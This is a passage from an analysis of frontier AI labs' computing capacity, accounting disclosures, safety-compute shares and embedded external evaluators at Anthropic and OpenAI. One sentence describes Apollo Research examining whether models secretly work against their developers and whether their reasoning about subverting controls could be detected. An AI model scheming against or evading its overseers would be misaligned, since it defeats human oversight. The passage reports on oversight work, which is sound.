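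It then has to divide them up. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025, without saying whether she was measuring chips, power or dollars. The cloud half includes chips that Google rents to other companies, Anthropic among them, but also DeepMind's Gemini models running for business customers. The other half includes DeepMind's research and the consumer version of Gemini, alongside advertising, search, maps and translation. Epoch AI's calculation is:

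- DeepMind's part of the cloud half: 50% × 35% = about 17.5% of Google's running fleet.
- DeepMind's part of the other half: 50% × 57% = about 28.5%.
- Total: 46% of 3.42 million, or about 1.58 million H100-equivalents.

The 35% and 57% are mostly guesswork, as Epoch AI admits. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, attributed roughly 40% of Google's compute to DeepMind's training alone. If half the fleet serves the cloud business, only 10% would be left for consumer Gemini, advertising and every other internal use, which seems too little. One of the two figures is probably wrong, or they measure different things.

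Meta's recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, are the main complication in estimating its lab's computing capacity. They are also large models and run on many of the same kinds of chips. Meta said in early 2025 that most of its capital spending that year would go to its "core business", but this only loosely limits the lab's share, because capital spending also pays for things other than AI. If 70% of it went to AI and 51% to the core business, that 51% could include all the non-AI spending, leaving as little as 21% of the total, or 30% of the AI part, for recommenders. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the lab gets about half of Meta's running chips. It bases this partly on offhand remarks on a podcast and calls the estimate "vibe-sy".

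| Lab | Median estimate, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | What the 1.9 GW measures, and the chip mix |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Share of Google's fleet |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A rival's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Share of Meta's fleet |
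| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | When new chips came online |

The intervals are too wide to rank the top labs. DeepMind could have had considerably more compute than OpenAI, or barely half as much.

### Models that run on a partner's chips

Analysts also have to decide whether a lab's total should include the chips that its cloud partners use to sell access to its models, since the lab may not be able to switch those chips to research. Epoch AI follows each lab's accounting. It excludes the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models, because OpenAI didn't pay for them and, before 2026, recorded only 20% of the revenue from them. Including them could raise OpenAI's total by up to roughly 25%. Anthropic pays for the chips its partners use to run Claude and records all the revenue, so Epoch AI counts them, and estimates that they made up about 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

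The published totals for the two companies therefore measure slightly different things, which can change the comparison even if every measurement is correct. The totals put Anthropic's compute at 68% of OpenAI's. Taking partner-hosted chips out of Anthropic's total lowers that to about 62%, and adding the full 25% to OpenAI's total instead lowers it to about 55%.

### Capacity doesn't reveal use

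Epoch AI counts a chip as "used" if the lab has it available, even if it is idle, and doesn't model utilisation. Knowing the size of a cluster doesn't tell outsiders how many chips a lab uses in a training run. Meta announced that it would train frontier models on a cluster of 100,000 H100s, but the largest training run it disclosed in 2025, for a model it never released, used 32,000.

A fleet of 1.74 million H100-equivalents supplies about 15.2 billion GPU-hours in a year. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million GPU-hours at 40% utilisation, which is less than 0.5% of that total. The whole fleet could finish the run in about 40 hours if every chip could work on it at once. Epoch AI's median for OpenAI is 490,000 H100-equivalents above the low end of its interval, and that difference alone is enough computing capacity to complete about 60 such runs in a year. An outsider therefore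 cannot detect a single run from the capacity figures.

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between building models and serving customers in 2025, but it inferred this from reports of OpenAI's spending.

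## What do company accounts reveal about spending on training and experiments?

Epoch AI used OpenAI's spending to infer how the company divided its computing power, because even secretive companies have to record their spending carefully. They must sort their costs into categories for their accounts, and those that sell shares to the public must also publish these accounts.

### Where compute appears in the accounts

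Many companies sort costs by purpose. They put compute that serves paying customers under cost of revenue (the cost of delivering what they sold) and compute for experiments and training under research and development (R&D). Other companies sort costs by what they bought, so a single line for computing can include both uses.

A lab that rents chips records the rent as an expense in the months when it has them, while a company that buys chips spreads their cost over the years it expects to use them. If a company pays $6 billion upfront for chips it expects to use for six years, its expenses rise by $1 billion a year. An outsider therefore can't directly compare Google's capital spending with OpenAI's cloud bill.

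Long leases and purchase commitments are agreements to spend money in the future. Once a lease begins, the company records the rent it still owes as a liability on its balance sheet. Leases that haven't begun and contracts to buy computing power in later years appear only in the notes to the accounts.

In the United States, a company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a registration statement, usually a Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An independent auditor has to check the annual figures in it. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the statement misstated or omitted something that would have mattered to a reasonable investor. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but its directors and the banks selling the shares have a defence if they investigated with reasonable care. A lab takes much less risk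 when it publishes a compute figure in a blog post.

These protections have gaps. SEC staff read the document and ask questions, but they don't certify it. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Figures for part of a year are usually unaudited. The newsletter capefearadvisors points out in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that the auditor's account of what was hardest to check doesn't appear until the company's first annual report.

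### Anthropic's filing

Anthropic's *S-1* became public on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (Rowan, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was $16.286 billion. In the first half of 2025, it spent $2.334 billion, twice its revenue.

A week later Anthropic filed an amendment with third-quarter results. Its compute and infrastructure expense that quarter was $9.863 billion, more than in the entire first half. In the table below, the figures for the first two quarters of 2026 are calculated from the half-year total and Sacra's *Anthropic*, which puts second-quarter revenue at 2.08 times compute expense.

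| Period | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute and infrastructure ($ billion) | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, full year | 4.585 | 7.33 | 160% |
| 2026, first quarter | 4.731 | 3.4 | 72% |
| 2026, second quarter | 11.555 | 5.6 | 48% |
| 2026, third quarter | 16.956 | 9.863 | 58% |

All the 2026 figures come from unaudited statements (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

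Anthropic's compute spending rose by about 78% between the second and third quarters, but the amount of compute probably rose by much less. About $5 billion of the third-quarter bill was for compute under short-term contracts, which the company said cost "significantly more" than the same compute under its multi-year deals. If the short-term compute cost twice as much, and Anthropic had used none in the second quarter, the third-quarter bill would have been about $7.4 billion at long-term prices, a rise of only a third. Longer comparisons have the same problem. According to an analysis by You, Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023, but the amount of compute may not have grown at the same rate.

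Anthropic reports compute as a single expense, but it also estimated how much of the first-half total went to each use. Most went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Serving customers therefore cost less than $3 billion, or under 18% of revenue, while R&D cost more than $4.5 billion.

That is probably more than in all of 2025. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference for customers that year. On those figures, inference for customers made up 40% of compute spending in 2025 and less than a third in the first half of 2026. A real fall of that size would be surprising, since revenue in those six months was 14 times what it had been a year earlier. Cheaper inference or a surge in research could explain it. But the 2025 figures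 are secondhand, and Anthropic may have divided spending between the two uses differently in its filing.

A lab has a motive to count borderline computing jobs as research, because this makes its product look cheaper to run, and investors care a lot about that. Moving a tenth of Anthropic's first-half compute bill between research and serving customers would change the apparent cost of serving customers by 5.5% of revenue. An auditor can check that a company consistently applies a reasonable method for classifying jobs, but more than one method can be reasonable.

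Anthropic's net losses are a poor guide to its compute spending. It lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, nine times what it spent on compute. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, attributes $72.4 billion of that loss to changes in the value of convertible notes and similar financial instruments, which cost the company no cash. The operating loss for the same period, which excludes those changes, was $693 million. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company blamed the third-quarter loss on expensive short-term compute and a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations.

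### What Anthropic has promised to buy

The filing shows that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. Sacra reports that $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and about $447.5 billion before 2031. Almost all of the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. The $69.8 billion is about three-quarters more than the $39.5 billion that four quarters like the third quarter of 2026 would cost.

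The October version described the commitments separately and left the total blank, so readers had trouble finding it at first. Forlini counted $542–567 billion, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put it at roughly $800 billion. Some of the commitments were also changing quickly. The one to Google's cloud business rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the two versions.

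Companies can sometimes cancel their compute commitments early. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic made deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. SpaceX's prospectus, filed before most of those deals, describes an agreement for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or roughly $45 billion over three years. Either company can cancel that agreement with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is only ever committed to about three more months of payments, or $3.75 billion.

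The commitments also don't separate computing for research from computing for serving customers. Anthropic may not have decided how it will use a data centre that opens in 2029.

### OpenAI, SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta

OpenAI's accounts for 2025 were leaked. The journalist Ed Zitron reported the audited figures and the *Financial Times* verified them, according to capefearadvisors. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Its net loss was $60.4 billion, mostly because of a revaluation like Anthropic's.

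About half of the $34 billion, or $17 billion, went to Microsoft, as did about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue. The $17 billion is close to the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing that year, but the match may be partly a coincidence, since OpenAI also owed Microsoft a share of its revenue and rented chips from other suppliers. Neither figure separates training from experiments. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

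SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta publish regular accounts, but none reports its AI lab's spending separately. SpaceX comes closest. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, its AI business drove its first profit as a public company. But SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic and Google as well as supplying its own lab, so its AI business could make a large profit from rent even while the lab loses money.

Alphabet reports separate results for Google's consumer services, its cloud business and its smaller ventures. It groups the cost of shared AI research, including the development of its general-purpose models, with central costs such as legal fines. Meta reports separate results for its apps and its virtual-reality division, but not for Meta Superintelligence Labs. Because of these gaps, Epoch AI had to estimate the compute used by all three labs.

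Suppliers' filings disclose some of what the labs leave out. capefearadvisors found 999 SEC filings that named Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026, before Anthropic had published any of its own. Most came from investment funds that held a stake in Anthropic, but some described computing deals. TeraWulf, a data-centre company, reported a 20-year lease to Anthropic for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, with delivery in late 2027 and early 2028.

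Other suppliers disclosed less. The chipmaker Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of debt for chips that Anthropic would lease, but in its filing it called the beneficiary "a customer", though a press release named Anthropic. CoreWeave announced a deal with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, that doesn't appear in its SEC filings. Companies decide for themselves what is important enough to investors to disclose, and the SEC sometimes questions their decisions. In May 2026, SEC staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its agreement with Anthropic as a material contract. The staff were concerned with whether investors had enough information about a large source of revenue, and had no reason to ask what Anthropic would run on the chips.

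### Separating final training runs from other research

Even an exact figure for research compute would combine final training runs with the experiments that came before them. Epoch AI has separated the two for OpenAI and for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The Chinese companies listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their prospectuses gave their spending on research compute. Both companies had also published most of their models, so outsiders could estimate how many operations it took to train them.

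The method is to price each final run and compare the sum with the company's total research compute. Denain and Wu price a run with this formula:

Cost ($) ≈ FLOP ÷ (rated speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

A company pays for a training run before it releases the model, so Denain and Wu compare each year's releases with spending over a 12-month period that starts one quarter earlier. For MiniMax, they compare models released in 2025 with spending from October 2024 to September 2025. For Z.ai, they compare models released from October 2024 to September 2025 with spending from July 2024 to June 2025.

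| Company | Research compute | Final runs' share | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax, 2024–25 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |
| Z.ai, 2024–25 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |

"Everything else" includes experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. DeepSeek's $5.6 million for V3 belongs in the "final runs" column, and there is no published figure for its spending on everything else.

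To estimate the error, Denain and Wu ran the calculation 50,000 times with different plausible values for utilisation, price and any unknown FLOP counts. In each round they drew one utilisation and one price and used them for every model. Separate draws for each model would have let an overestimate for one cancel an underestimate for another, making the final range too narrow. Rental prices tend to move together across the market, but training runs may not all have the same utilisation.

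### OpenAI's share depends on one model

Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on training and research compute in 2024 relies on documents that OpenAI showed investors that September and journalists later saw. Spending for the last quarter was therefore a projection. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which would make the $1 billion half of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, and added the resulting $2 billion to the $3 billion for training.

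The two-year assumption makes little difference. If OpenAI had spread the cost over three years, research compute would total $6 billion and the final runs' share would be 8%. If it had not spread the cost, that share would be 12%.

GPT-4.5 accounts for about four-fifths of OpenAI's estimated spending on final runs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip per hour. The geometric means of these ranges give a cost of about $390 million. OpenAI probably trained the model between May and September 2024 but didn't release it until February 2025. If Epoch AI had compared 2024 spending with 2024 releases, it would have left GPT-4.5 out, and final runs' share of spending would have fallen to around 2%. The one-quarter shift it used instead seems right in this case, since the training took place in 2024.

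### MiniMax's share depends on a video model

MiniMax's figure is also less certain than it looks, because the company published little about how it trained Hailuo 02, its video generator. Denain and Wu's median estimate is that the final run cost $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. They consider this reasonable partly because Hailuo products brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, and companies tend to spend more on training models that matter commercially. That is weak evidence, since a model that sells well can still be cheap to train.

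Without the Hailuo models, the median share falls from 22.6% to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. In money, final runs fall from about $32 million to about $17 million. (The difference isn't exactly $18 million because medians from a simulation don't add up like ordinary sums.) Adding Hailuo 02 back at different prices shows how much depends on it:

- At $5 million, final runs cost about $22 million, or 16% of research compute.
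- At $18 million, they cost about $35 million, or 25%.
- At $51 million, they cost about $68 million, or 48%.

Final runs are a minority in all three cases, but only just in the last.

The 12.2% figure is too low for the share of compute spending that went to final runs of MiniMax's models other than Hailuo, its video model. It leaves out Hailuo's final runs but still counts the experiments behind them in the total. If 30% of MiniMax's research compute spending went to video, the total for everything else would be about $99 million, and final runs would be about 17% of that.

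Denain and Wu put MiniMax's research compute spending at $141 million for the four quarters to September 2025, but Epoch AI's separate breakdown of company spending gives $142 million for just the last three of those quarters. Both figures come from the prospectus, so the two analyses may count different items or one may have the wrong period. If MiniMax did spend $142 million in three quarters and spent at the same rate in the other one, its research compute would total about $189 million, and final runs would account for about 17% of it. Z.ai's figures are also odd, because it reported $216 million for a full year and $183 million for the second half, which leaves only $33 million for the first. If the real totals were higher, final runs would make up smaller shares, so these discrepancies don't weaken the main finding.

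### How far the finding extends

The finding that most research compute goes to something other than final runs holds up fairly well. Its most obvious weakness is that the shares measure money, and a dollar spent on experiments probably buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final runs. If experiments got half as many operations per dollar, final runs would account for about 17% of OpenAI's operations, 22% of Z.ai's and 37% of MiniMax's. For final runs to reach half of all operations, experiments would have to get less than 30% as many operations per dollar as final runs at MiniMax, and about 11% as many at OpenAI.

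The omissions bias the estimates in different directions. Z.ai's $216 million covers only what it paid other companies for computing services, and leaves out equipment it owned or leased. Including that equipment would further lower its 12.3% share for final runs. All three companies may also have trained private models for particular customers, and leaving those out makes the share of final runs look too small. Denain and Wu expect this effect to be minor, since such models were probably light modifications of released ones.

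Three companies are too few to explain why the shares differ. Denain and Wu consider whether companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can copy what works from the leaders. If so, they should use a larger share of their research compute for final runs. MiniMax seems to fit this pattern, but Z.ai, which is also behind the frontier, has almost the same share as OpenAI. MiniMax fits mainly because of its video model Hailuo, whose cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without Hailuo, MiniMax's median is practically the same as Z.ai's, so the pattern deserves little weight.

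The shares also may not apply to frontier labs in 2026. OpenAI's figure is for 2024, before labs had scaled up reinforcement learning. Anthropic's filing now gives a much better total for research compute than Epoch AI had for OpenAI, but Anthropic doesn't publish how many FLOP it uses to train its models, so outsiders can't work out what the final training runs cost.

Kaplan's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations allows a rough check on how much of the company's research compute spending went to final training runs. On Denain and Wu's assumptions for pretraining, a run of 10^26 operations costs $120 million to $560 million. Anthropic spent more than $4.5 billion on research compute in the first half of the year, so one such run would be at most about 12% of that. Final runs could add up to considerably more than 12%, because Anthropic released several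 models in 2026, some of them possibly larger, and reinforcement learning costs more per operation. But several runs would have to be near the expensive end to make up half of the spending.

### What accounts leave out

Company accounts do not list spending by training run. A lab that spent $1 billion on a single failed run would report the same research expense as a lab that spent it on 10,000 experiments at $100,000 each. A regulator would want to know whether a lab had tried to build a much larger model or had run experiments that might have led to better training methods, but could not tell from the accounts or the invoices behind them.

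Spending on safety research is equally hard to find. An hour of chip time costs the same whether a researcher uses it to look for deception in a model or to make training faster, and accounting rules don't require a company to separate the two. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed its estimate that safety work took about 6% of its research compute in one week of July.

The spending categories in company accounts can be vague. OpenAI's investor documents listed training and research separately, but Epoch AI added them together because it doesn't know how the company distinguished them. An experiment may also serve several purposes. Suppose a lab trains a small model to test a cheaper way of running chatbots, and the method later speeds up reinforcement learning. The accounts would correctly record the cost as R&D, but a reader would not know whether the lab had been trying to save money or to build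 a more capable model.

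## What do labs disclose voluntarily, to the public and to outside evaluators?

Accounting rules don't require labs to separate safety research from their other research, so outsiders have to rely on what labs volunteer. The best-known figure comes from a promise OpenAI made in 2023.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort".

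The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into its broader research. A few days later, half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had never given it the promised compute, only a much smaller amount from a regular budget that the company reassessed every quarter. According to Quartz, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. A later *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share at 1–2% of compute, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

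OpenAI told US senators later in 2024 that it was keeping the commitment and had always intended it for safety work across the whole company. That's hard to reconcile with the announcement, in which "this effort" seems to mean the new team's work. But OpenAI had worded the promise so loosely that it's difficult to say how much compute the team should have had. One of Fortune's sources said nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year.

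OpenAI's power figures, which it published much later, show how much this matters. They give about 0.2 GW for 2023 and 0.6 GW for 2024. Suppose the compute "secured to date" was the 2023 fleet:

- All 20% at once would be 40 megawatts, or 20% of the 2023 fleet but only 7% of the 2024 fleet.
- A first instalment of 5% would be 10 megawatts, or between 2% and 5% of the fleet as it grew.

A share of 1–2% fell far short of the promise if OpenAI owed the team the full 20% immediately, but the shortfall was much smaller if it owed 5% in the first year. "Secured" might also have included chips on order, which would make the amount owed larger in either case.

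Outsiders couldn't have made even this rough calculation in 2023, because OpenAI hadn't published its computing capacity. It also didn't publish a schedule, a definition of the work that counted, or a record of what the team received. Nearly everything the public knows about the outcome comes from people who talked to journalists.

### Anthropic's week in July

Anthropic has published a measurement of compute it had already used, which is more informative than a promise. On 17 September 2026, five days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, Anthropic released measurements of how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's reason for including compute allocation: "compute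 is among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

Anthropic estimated that from 13 to 20 July, safety work took about 6% of its research compute and AI-driven research and development took about 12%, EconoTimes reported. The first figure depends on the work's purpose, and the second on who was directing it. Wheatley explains that Anthropic distinguishes between AI that "collaborates" with people and AI that "leads" by making more consequential decisions, such as choosing the direction of research. An AI agent can lead a safety experiment, so the two shares may overlap, and adding them could count some work twice.

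Neither share includes compute for serving customers, so it is misleading to compare the 6% with OpenAI's promised 20%, which was a share of all the compute OpenAI had secured. Research took more than half of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. If the same was true in July, safety work got between 3% and 6% of the company's total. Research compute cost over $170 million a week on average in the first half, so 6% would be at least $10 million a week and 12% at least $20 million.

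Anthropic calls the figures a snapshot and expects them to shift if labs coordinate to slow down. It also discusses how such figures could support a policy, such as one that reserves compute for safety work or limits the share available to AI research agents.

A compute share is a poor measure of safety effort, though, because much safety work needs people more than chips. A researcher can spend a month reading transcripts of a model's behaviour and use almost no compute. If a lab doubled its safety staff and the new hires all did this kind of work, its share would barely change. A badly designed experiment, on the other hand, can use a lot of compute. The share also depends on how much compute the lab's other work uses. If Anthropic increased its safety compute by 50% while its total research compute doubled, the share would fall from 6% to 4.5%.

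A lab's reported safety share also depends on what it counts as safety research. A single reinforcement learning run can make a model both more honest and better at writing code. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to err toward counting work as capabilities research, because a company under pressure to cut such research has a reason to relabel it. A lab that wants to look responsible has the same incentive when it reports its safety share.

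The safety share also depends on which week is chosen. If Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's median estimate for the end of 2025, and used half of them for research, its research would have used about 100 million GPU-hours a week, of which 6% is 6 million. A training run on 100,000 H100s would use about 17 million GPU-hours in that week. If those chips had been idle instead, the safety share would have been about 7%, so one ordinary training run doesn't distort the figure much. A burst of safety testing could distort it far more, since moving another 36,000 chips to safety work for the week would have doubled the share to 12%.

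Anthropic chose the week and published the result two months later, when it could already have seen the figures for several other weeks. There's no evidence that it picked a flattering one, and 6% is not an impressive share. Still, the figure makes it unlikely that safety work usually took a fifth of Anthropic's research compute in mid-2026, unless the week was very unusual or the definition of safety work was very strict. A figure for one week can't show whether the share was rising or falling.

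OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX don't appear to have published a comparable breakdown. OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity and, in November 2026, published data on how well its models predict text, but neither shows how much compute goes to safety. Outsiders can use remarks by Google and Meta to guess how much compute their labs get, but not what the labs do with it.

### Who gets inside, and on what terms

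Anthropic doesn't intend to publish all the records behind its figures. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites compute and training information as examples of material too commercially sensitive to share publicly. Its alternative is to let outside evaluators see such material and publish their conclusions.

The main evaluator is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff got company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require them to redact certain sensitive information. Anthropic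 also works with other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in the industry it will be evaluating. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for them.

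Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-level access as well. The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Each works within an agreed scope, and the protocols cover a secure on-site environment, disputes, conflicts of interest and conversations with employees. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

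Two of the assessors have described what they agreed to:

- Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the group planned to examine models during training, evaluations and internal use, and whether anyone would be able to detect a model's reasoning about subverting its controls.
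- Transluce has six weeks on site to review the quality and scope of the tests that OpenAI runs on its models' behaviour after pretraining, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Neither plan includes compute allocation. OpenAI describes the whole programme as an evaluation of alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so even if it works perfectly, it may not show how much compute OpenAI gives to safety research.

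Safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's new safety programme fell far short of what the company had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), though he welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge by companies to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks this may be true, because the accord is a much weaker commitment than Altman's.

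Apollo and OpenAI soon disagreed about what the agreed scope meant. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* adds that the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the agreement. But Apollo had negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". Without that right, the public might have seen only a finished report and assumed that Apollo had examined everything it wanted to.

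### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's work at Anthropic is a better test of what evaluators can tell the public about compute, because METR did look at compute. The 11-week assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, mostly before Anthropic announced the new access arrangement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR's staff did about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

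METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that the information could help other developers go faster.

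METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, though some of the withheld evidence was hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

The reader still has to trust METR's judgement. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. The redactions matter more here than they might for a simple count of GPU-hours, because experts could reasonably read the evidence in different ways, and outsiders can't provide a useful second reading. For example, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*,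 disputes METR's explanation of the faster progress, and a published monthly series of Anthropic's research compute would help resolve the disagreement.

Outside evaluators' access did reveal one difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it believed privately. In the public version of its August risk report, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was accurate, but a reader would probably have imagined a lower number.

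In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR can't act as a real check because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw.

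Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR has also criticised Anthropic since Gyges wrote. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. This criticism is some evidence that social ties haven't silenced METR. The point about authority still holds, because Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the arrangement as voluntary and proposes that legislation include embedded evaluators.

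### Are there good reasons for secrecy?

Anthropic said it made its redactions because publication would help competitors, and this is convincing for some kinds of information. Most research compute goes to experiments, many of which fail. If a lab revealed that it had moved half its experiments to one training method, rivals could learn what works without running the failed experiments themselves. People who want AI development to slow down have their own reason to keep such details private.

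Concern about competitors is a weak reason to withhold broad shares of compute from past months, though it justifies withholding methods and perhaps the timing of large training runs. A competitor can't do much with the fact that safety work took 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one week. Anthropic published that number shortly before its planned stock market debut, when it had strong reason to protect its lead.

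For more sensitive figures, the usual proposal is the confidential reporting that Chan and colleagues recommend, with the government publishing only industry totals. Totals would protect each company's information fairly well, but they would also hide the companies that outsiders most want to know about. Suppose a regulator announced that five labs together gave 5% of their research compute to safety. If the labs' shares of research compute matched their shares of capacity in Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI would have about 28% of it. OpenAI could then be giving 1% to safety while the others averaged 6.6%, and the published figure would still be 5%. Outsiders could not have used such a total to check OpenAI's promise of 20%.

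A confidential report could still work if the regulator or evaluator could announce whether a particular lab had kept a particular promise. The promise would have to be precise, and the evidence would have to leave little room for interpretation. METR's experience suggests that such evidence won't always be available.

Security is a weaker objection to publishing compute shares. Anthropic points out that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and a thief would want to know which machines hold a model and who has access to them, but a percentage reveals none of this. Confidential reporting could make the security problem worse if labs had to send a regulator job logs like those Dean and Larsen propose, because a copy on a government server would give hackers a second target. Letting auditors inspect the logs on the lab's premises would avoid the extra copy.

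Labs also have to worry about antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. If labs exchanged detailed compute plans, a plaintiff could use the exchange as evidence of coordination.

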